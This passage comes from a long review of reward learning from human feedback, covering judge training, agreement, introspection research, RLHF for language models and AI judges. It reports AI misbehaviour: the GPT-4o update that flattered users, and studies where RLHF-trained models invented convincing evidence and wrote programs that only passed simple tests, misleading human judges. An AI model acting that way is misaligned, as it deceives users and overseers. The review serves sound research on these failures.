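Many participants also failed the comprehension checks. In the main training experiment, the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people, but only one of the 11 who had learned about regret. In the question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. The remaining participants understood the game unusually well, so the results are a weak guide to what non-experts would do.

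Training also takes time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay participants about $15 an hour, and paid $7.50 for sessions with training and $3.75 for sessions without. This implies that the sessions took about 30 and 15 minutes, each for 50 answers. An untrained person could have used the extra 15 minutes to give at least 50 more answers. Asking a new question takes no extra time, though training could still be worthwhile for someone who will judge clips for weeks.

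More agreement with the learner's model did not always produce better agents. People trained to use total reward followed the rule well, but a learner that assumed total reward did badly with their answers. The researchers traced much of the problem to a lack of pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the task sooner than the other. Without such pairs, the answers cannot determine the constant added to the reward at each step. Adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs improved the agents.

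The same learner did well with answers from people trained to use regret, even though their answers violated its assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had learned how far each move falls short of the best one. An agent can use such scores in the map it trained on, but they would mislead it if the destination moved, because moving right scores well only while the destination is on the right.

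### Better communication or bending the person

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. The goal could hardly change in these experiments, because the researchers had set it and told everyone the scoring. Under those conditions, training teaches people how to report their judgements. An answer could mean "this clip earned more" or "this was the better decision", and an agreed rule removes that ambiguity for the learning agent.

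Participants found the regret rule more natural than the total reward rule, though. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to choose by total reward gave their rule an average of 4.2, while those taught regret gave theirs 6.3. The total reward group had to ignore where the van was heading, which they would normally have taken into account. Someone judging a real robot by total reward may leave out what worries them most, such as that the robot, though it has done nothing wrong yet, is rolling towards the stairs.

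The researchers could not have detected such a loss, because they scored every agent by the rules they had taught. A better test would let people pursue their own goals, train some of them to follow a rule, and then ask everyone which of the resulting agents they prefer. Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to choose a model that people already come close to following than to train them to follow a different one.

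People also adjust their answers without being trained to do so. Treiman and colleagues reported in 2024 that people playing a bargaining game rejected more unfair offers when they knew their choices would train an AI system. They seem to have been teaching it how people should behave, as well as showing what they themselves wanted.

### Agreement between judges and with oneself

Two people with the same goal will sometimes disagree. If each independently picks the wrong clip in one pair out of ten, they will give the same answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. One person who judged the same pairs twice, and had forgotten the first answers, would also repeat 82% of them. If people agree with each other much less often than with themselves, they probably want different things. If they agree with neither each other nor themselves very often, the pairs are hard or the judges are careless.

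Neither figure would reveal a mistake that everyone makes every time. People may all misjudge depth from the same camera angle, or all believe a language model that has learned to sound convincing.

Direct measurements of agreement between judges are easier to find for text than for agent behaviour. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of written answers and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group called a tie while the other named a winner. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether the answers differed enough to name a winner. Without the option of a tie, some of these pairs would have received opposite verdicts.

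In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used crowdworkers to gather the largest collection of human labels for robot behaviour, covering 30 tasks and more than 15 million time steps. The team filtered the labels twice to remove unreliable ones. Agents trained on the remaining labels could compete with agents trained on carefully hand-written rewards, so crowds can supply usable judgements of robots, at least after filtering.

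Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, argue that these labels conflict both because people disagree with each other and because the same person may judge the same pair differently at another time. Their system fits four reward models at once and mixes them in proportions that depend on the clip. It had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, although it did not score highest on every task.

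This doesn't show that the system had separated people with different tastes. The proportions depend only on the clip, so the system has to make the same prediction for two people even when they disagree about a pair. It could represent a crowd that cares about speed in some clips and balance in others, but not one in which half the people always put speed first. The system would need to know who gave each answer to represent that second crowd.

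There is even less evidence on fatigue. After the spaceship experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how hard it had been to stay focused, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Those trained to use regret averaged 2.4 and those trained to use total reward averaged 1.2, a statistically significant difference. The regret group also felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned, averaging 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0 for the total reward group. The researchers suspect that mental strain explains why the regret training did not carry over to the new game.

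That is possible, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, and the figure measures how people felt about the whole study, not whether their answers got worse. To measure fatigue, a researcher could put the pairs in random order, repeat some of them, and compare early and late answers from the same person. Without random order, late pairs may be harder to judge simply because the agent normally improves during training.

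### Choosing questions for a crowd

Inconsistent labels also weaken the case for letting the learner choose its questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of tracking a neural network's uncertainty about the reward. Each learner started with eight answers, then asked 60 questions about simulated robots, chosen either at random or for information gain.

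With a simulated judge that made mistakes on about 5% to 15% of pairs, three of the five methods learned significantly faster from chosen questions than from random ones. When the researchers used the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF* instead, none of the five did better with chosen questions, and none became good at predicting the crowd's answers.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labels mix the preferences of different people, while each of their methods estimates a single set of preferences. Another possible reason is that the crowd erred more on close pairs than the information-gain calculation assumed. A learner that predicts answers poorly also has little basis for choosing the question that would teach it most. If the answers used for testing came from the same crowd, their errors would lower every method's score and could hide a small advantage.

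The result fits the findings of Christiano and colleagues and of Ibarz and colleagues, who chose clips by disagreement between reward models and often did no better than with random choice. Yuan and colleagues also describe random selection as competitive with active selection in many environments. Active selection worked better in Merker and colleagues' study, where each learner dealt with one person and a short list of known features.

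*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) reports that active selection helped with a simulated crowd. The learner asked about the actions it was least sure of, estimated how reliable each trainer was, and learned faster in most tasks. All the trainers' answers came from one previously trained agent, with different amounts of error. Every question therefore had one right answer, and the learner only had to find out which trainers to trust, whereas in a real crowd two perfectly reliable people may want different things.

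### How well people know their own reasons

Explanations could help resolve such disagreements if people know why they chose as they did. The best-known evidence that they often don't comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked.

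Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements and instead offer a plausible theory. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this the same year by varying what people read about a job applicant, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee in an interview. Participants rated her on several qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. For most qualities, their reports were closer to outsiders' guesses than to the real effects. For intelligence, however, they identified quite accurately which facts had influenced them.

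This exception matters for reward learning. People who are asked why a car drove badly can probably report that it nearly hit a cyclist, since everyone knows that this makes driving bad. But such common-sense reports are the least useful to a learner that could have guessed them.

Critics soon questioned how general the conclusion was. In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the materials. Researchers identify the true cause by comparing responses to different versions, but participants can't know how they would have responded to a version they didn't see. Smith and Miller argued that psychologists should ask when people have access to their reasons, not whether they do. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) add that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept preferring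 the latest pair unless it seemed worse. If so, "it seemed the best quality" was a fair account of their thinking, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which they compared the pairs.

More recent work on choices between options with several listed attributes is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues estimated from people's choices how much weight they gave each attribute, and found that people's own reports of those weights were fairly accurate on average. This task is much closer than the stockings study to what Basu and colleagues ask of their drivers, because the attributes are visible and really differ. But the participants could read the attributes from a list, while someone watching a robot has to notice them first.

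Explanations still cannot remove the risk shown by the stocking result. If people favour a clip because it is on the right, they will give some other reason for choosing it. A designer can deal with this by randomly swapping which clip appears on each side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained their learner on each answer twice, once with the clips reversed, so that it could not learn a preference for one side.

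### Reasons for choices people did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment on what they call *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when later suspicions were included.

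The rest explained a choice they had not made, often as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that appeared only in the photograph they had not chosen. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues found much the same in 2010 when they secretly switched jams and teas in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and had an interviewer guide some participants through their memory of choosing. These participants detected 80% of the switches, while those without the interview detected about a third.

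Choice blindness shows that a fluent, specific reason is weak evidence that someone meant to make the choice, though it does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Suppose someone means to pick clip A but presses the key for B, and then sees the question "Why did you prefer B?" They may well think of something good about B. A learner that uses Basu and colleagues' formula would then count one slip as two pieces of evidence that the person prefers B.

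Explaining a choice they did not make can change what people think. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions and found that their later attitudes moved towards the altered answers. The shift was larger when people had also explained the altered answers, and some of it lasted a week. Someone training a robot who picks the wrong clip by mistake might similarly come to prefer it after explaining the choice. Replaying both clips before asking for the reason would give people a better chance of noticing the mistake.

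### Whether giving reasons changes the choice

The drivers in Basu and colleagues' study made more consistent comparisons when they also named a feature, though perhaps only because their pairs were easier. Psychologists have often found the reverse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with expert tasters' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

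A later study by Wilson and colleagues (1993) measured people's own satisfaction, which is a better standard than agreement with experts because people can disagree with experts about jam without being wrong. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster and were less happy with it a few weeks later. The researchers' explanation is that people give weight to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what they enjoy.

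In a 1996 study by Gary Levine, Jamin Halberstadt and Robert Goldstone, people rated drawings of faces that varied in several features. Those who thought about their reasons weighted the features less consistently from one rating to the next. A reward model fitted to such answers would have no single set of weights to estimate.

John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating factual quantities such as the length of a river. Giving reasons seems to help when people can work out the answer step by step, and to hurt when the answer depends on an overall impression.

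Some judgements about an agent are close to questions of fact, such as whether a robot arm kept the mug upright. Others are closer to matters of taste, such as whether a backflip looked elegant or a ride felt comfortable. People most need an alternative to writing a reward function when the goal is a matter of taste. A person who explains why one backflip is better may start to favour height and speed because those qualities are easy to name.

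The order of the questions also matters. Wilson and Schooler's students analysed their reasons before they rated the jams, while most of the systems in the previous section collect the choice first. An explanation given afterwards can't affect a first choice. But someone who answers hundreds of queries soon learns to expect the question "why?" and may begin to choose whichever clip is easier to defend. Asking for reasons on a random fraction of queries, without warning, would reduce this effect and let researchers measure it.

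A learning agent can choose its next query to test a reason someone has given, which is an advantage over the jam and stockings studies.

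## Evidence from training and deploying language models

Most of the training studies so far involved no more than a few dozen people. Companies that build language models have bought many more judgements and released the resulting systems to the public. In these systems, the agent is the language model, each action adds a short piece of text, and a trajectory is a whole answer.

### Rankings in bulk

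OpenAI used rankings on a large scale to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages of training. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of them. The contractors then ranked models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model to score its answers.

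About 40 contractors did this work, hired by OpenAI through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI chose people who did well on a test of their ability to spot harmful answers and their sensitivity to different groups' preferences. They had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions, much more guidance than Christiano and colleagues' contractors got. But most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what someone else wanted.

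For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which was faster than comparing them separately. Ranking nine answers takes at least 19 comparisons, so someone who read both answers for every comparison would read at least 38 answers instead of nine. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, 36 for nine answers, and fitted them with the Bradley–Terry penalty.

When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model *overfitted*, meaning it matched the training data too closely and did worse on new answers. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and averaging their penalties. This also saved computing, because the reward model scored each answer only once.

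The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and people made independent mistakes, each contractor would have been wrong about one pair in six. The contractors who judged progress in Atari clips for Ibarz and colleagues were wrong only 5% to 10% of the time, but some of the disagreement about text is probably a matter of taste. A second group of contractors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have made people more consistent, though that wasn't its main purpose.

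Ranking many answers is now only one of several labelling formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, shows an interface from Anthropic in which a person chats with a model and picks the better of two replies. It adds that the effects of small changes to such interfaces are not well understood. Developers can also do without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry penalty directly to the language model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Language models now often write explanations that people used to supply.

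### Marking the errors in an answer

A comparison of two long answers doesn't show which sentences were wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unsupported statements, and missing information.

A separate reward model learned to detect each kind of error. The language model received a reward of 0.5 for each sentence with no factual error and −0.5 for each sentence with one. It also received 0.3 for each relevant clause, −0.3 for each irrelevant one, and a score for completeness at the end.

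The same workers also compared answers in pairs, the usual method. Comparing four answers this way took about six minutes per question, as did marking the errors in one answer. This is one of the few studies in which explanations and comparisons took about the same time. Writing an answer from scratch would have taken about 15 minutes.

The language model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of all three kinds than the one trained on comparisons. On 200 test questions, people found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They judged 30.5% of its answers better overall and 24.5% worse, a smaller difference. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. Training on marked errors therefore clearly reduced the kinds of errors people marked, but the evidence that it made answers better overall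 is weak.

Someone also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter, and the reward models rated them less accurate and less complete. With comparisons, the person judging the answers makes this trade-off.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether knowing where an error is helps on its own. An automatic detector scored text for toxicity, and the language model received either one score for the whole text or the change in score after each sentence. These changes add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. The model rewarded after each sentence ended with a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the model that received a single score, but its training requires running the detector after every sentence.

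### Written feedback from people

People can also say in their own words what is wrong with an output. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to read summaries of Reddit posts and describe each summary's most serious shortcoming. A language model wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to follow the feedback best. GPT-3 then learned to imitate the chosen revisions.

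After the model was trained on 5,000 of these revisions, its summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 27.3% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries and 28.9% for one trained on human summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

The team fitted a reward model to comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. The chosen summaries beat those from all the models trained by imitation, although generating 64 summaries for every post takes far more computing. In a separate test, combining the two methods raised the success rate against human summaries to 50.8%, so written feedback and comparisons seem to provide different information.

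The team also tested how much the human comments contributed to the revisions. People preferred the language model's revised summary 59.4% of the time when it was written without feedback, and 63.9% of the time when it was written with feedback. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about two thirds of the gain came without human comments. Similarly, in Nayak and colleagues' robot study, smoothing the reward helped at least as much as adding reasons.

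Results also depend on who writes the feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier report on the method, describes roughly human-level summaries after only 100 pieces of feedback. The researchers wrote that feedback themselves and often said what the improved summary should contain. With 100 pieces from hired annotators, the trained model did worse than the existing model that had written the original summaries. The earlier report also used a lower standard for "human-level". Its human summaries came from Reddit, and people preferred the ones written for the later study 72% of the time.

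Data collection and human evaluation for the 2023 study cost $40,000. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on a third and wrote an ideal one, so the total doesn't show what the comments alone cost.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a much larger collection, with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 regions. Some wrote comments on how helpful an answer was, and others edited the answer to follow the comments. One model learned to write such comments and another to make such edits. Both can run while the system is answering a user, so it can improve an answer by producing more drafts, comments and edits. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance for its time. The system needs two rounds of human work for each training example and extra computing for each question it answers.

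### Explanations that models wrote

In Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, the explanations came from small language models. The team took two existing sets of comparisons and had a model explain why the preferred answer in each pair was better. The language model in training then learned to favour the preferred answer and to write the explanation, with

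penalty = DPO penalty − γ × ln P(explanation),

where γ sets how much the explanations count.

On one of the two data sets, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win about 60% of the time against the model's earlier version, while training with explanations needed 3,000. A language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers won. With explanations, the model's answers were also less than a fifth as long, and it got slightly more trivia questions right. Nobody had to write the explanations, but the method took more computing time.

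The team also shuffled the explanations among the pairs, a test that would have been useful in Nayak and colleagues' study. A model trained on the shuffled explanations won less than 1% of the time against the one trained on the originals, and a model trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10% of the time. The content of the explanations therefore matters, but these results may overstate how much. The same network writes both the explanations and the answers, so learning to write irrelevant explanations may have made its answers worse. Comparing the model trained on shuffled explanations with one trained on none would show how much harm the shuffled explanations did.

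When a model generates a reason for a verdict, it has no access to the judge's real reason. If someone preferred an answer because it sounded confident, the model might attribute the preference to clarity and completeness. Such explanations can teach a learner general facts about good writing, but they can't reveal what a particular person cared about.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies tasks with right answers, where the judge's taste matters less. A large model, Qwen3-235B, comments on each attempt by a much smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, which then tries again. Users want a good answer the first time, so the small model has to learn to answer well without the comments. One method trains it to give its improved second answer on the first try, and another trains it to predict the comments. The table shows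 how often its first answer was right.

| Task | Reward for right answers only | Learning from second answers | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500), first training set | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH500), second training set | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

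The gains were large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. The details in the comments helped, because the learner improved less from second answers written with comments that covered only whether the first answer was right. But the model that wrote the comments had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, and some of the gain may reflect its greater ability. It also had to comment on many attempts. A person who can recognise a correct solution but can't find the faulty step could not have written such comments.

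### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

Approval labels cost a developer little when users supply them without pay. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

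Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models, quotes part of OpenAI's explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward.

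Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward gives a frank reply 2 points and a flattering reply 1, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If both rewards have the same weight, the frank reply wins by 2.4 to 1.9. If the thumbs reward has three times the weight, the flattering reply wins by 3.7 to 3.2. This can happen even if every user honestly reports which replies they liked, so collecting more ratings would not correct it.

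Users also rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight to reduce this kind of problem.

OpenAI's account is a company's early assessment of its own product. It makes a plausible case that approval labels contributed to the flattery, but measuring how much they contributed would require an experiment that changed only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

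### Wrong answers that look right

Users can sometimes notice flattery, but a false answer that looks right is harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such answers more common. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

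The rewards were meant to imitate human judgement. For the story questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. The team had noticed that people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests, so it rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

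| Task | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | All judgements wrong before | All judgements wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from general comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The judges spent at least as much time as before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed simple tests. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

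Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, and in 86% to 88% of cases the language model could no longer work out the answer from what was left. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

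They then gave the full stories to both the language model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the new model but the stories still cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories.

This repeat covered only one of the three settings and didn't include human judges. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is less severe. Wen and colleagues' tests still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the story-task results are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a developer would normally make sure the models received the text they were asked about.

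Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model wasn't given the story because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. People do sometimes have to judge with too little information, as the reward model did, for example when they ask a language model about an unfamiliar medical treatment. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and write that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. Their doubts are about training on hired annotators' judgements.

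### Principles, checklists and AI judges

A language model can also judge answers, so the number of judgements is no longer limited by people's time. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote a list of principles, and a language model used them to criticise and revise answers and to choose the better answer in each pair. A *rubric* is usually more specific than these principles and lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain.

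*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests training language models with checklists drawn from users' requests. If a user asks for a polite refusal of under 100 words that doesn't mention money, the checklist would include each of those requirements, and an answer would score higher the better it met them. Training on these scores worked better than training on other automatic judgements on most benchmarks.

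One of the alternatives was Skywork, a leading reward model on a standard test of how well such models predict preferences. Training with Skywork produced much better results than training with checklists on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, but it made the language model worse on two tests of following instructions. How well a reward model predicts preferences is therefore a poor guide to what a language model will learn from it.

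A checklist works better for goals that people can spell out than for matters of taste. Its writer may also forget something, and a learner that is good at maximising its score may then neglect whatever is missing. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) proposes using several roles to generate a rubric, which might make omissions less likely.

AI models can judge pictures of behaviour too. In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to train a simulated robot arm. In each of 182 training rounds, Luna answered four queries about which images showed the most progress. The researchers fitted the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. The table shows how often the arm succeeded after training.

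| Source of the reward | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results varied too much for the table to show whether rankings or comparisons are better. However, training on the true reward worked far better on the door and button tasks than training on AI judgements, even though the judgements were plentiful.

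The study shows how much human time an AI judge can save. The main experiments included 120 training runs with 728 queries each, or about 87,000. At Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person would have needed more than 100 hours to answer them, and rankings would have taken longer. On the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues also tried one ranking of three images per round, which cut the queries per run from 728 to 182. With this setup, the arm succeeded 49% of the time on average, but runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

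The researchers still had to make each task easy to judge. They chose a camera position for each one and made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. When they tried a small open model as the judge on a different task, the arm never succeeded.

### Human errors that AI judges keep

An AI judge doesn't get tired or press the wrong key. Using one model with the same instructions for every judgment also removes disagreements between contractors with different tastes.

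In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that language models comparing two answers can favour one because of where it appears, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. Showing each pair in both orders helps to correct this. The models also tended to favour longer answers, and reversing the order doesn't correct that.

People often prefer longer answers too. In a test by Scheurer and colleagues, people preferred the longest of five revised summaries to a randomly chosen one 65% of the time. They preferred the revision that seemed to the language model to follow the feedback best only 56% of the time. Preferring the longer summary isn't always a mistake, since it may contain more useful information. But a judge that learns to reward length for its own sake will encourage padding. In one of Just and colleagues' data sets, the preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters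 and the rejected ones 1,124. Plain DPO produced worse results as it trained on more of these pairs, and Just and colleagues suspect that the model was exploiting length.

AI judges can also hide errors that disagreement between people would reveal, because a single judge may give the same wrong verdict every time and look reliable. A rubric can hide disagreement too, because its author has already decided what matters.

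The problem also affects how results are measured. Just and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which trained model was better, and Song and colleagues used language models to score creative writing. If the model that gives the training feedback and the model that scores the results share a bias, scores can rise without the answers getting better. Developers can look for this by asking people to check a random sample of verdicts, with enough time and information. The story questions in Wen and colleagues' study came with answers that three to five people had checked this way, with no time limit.
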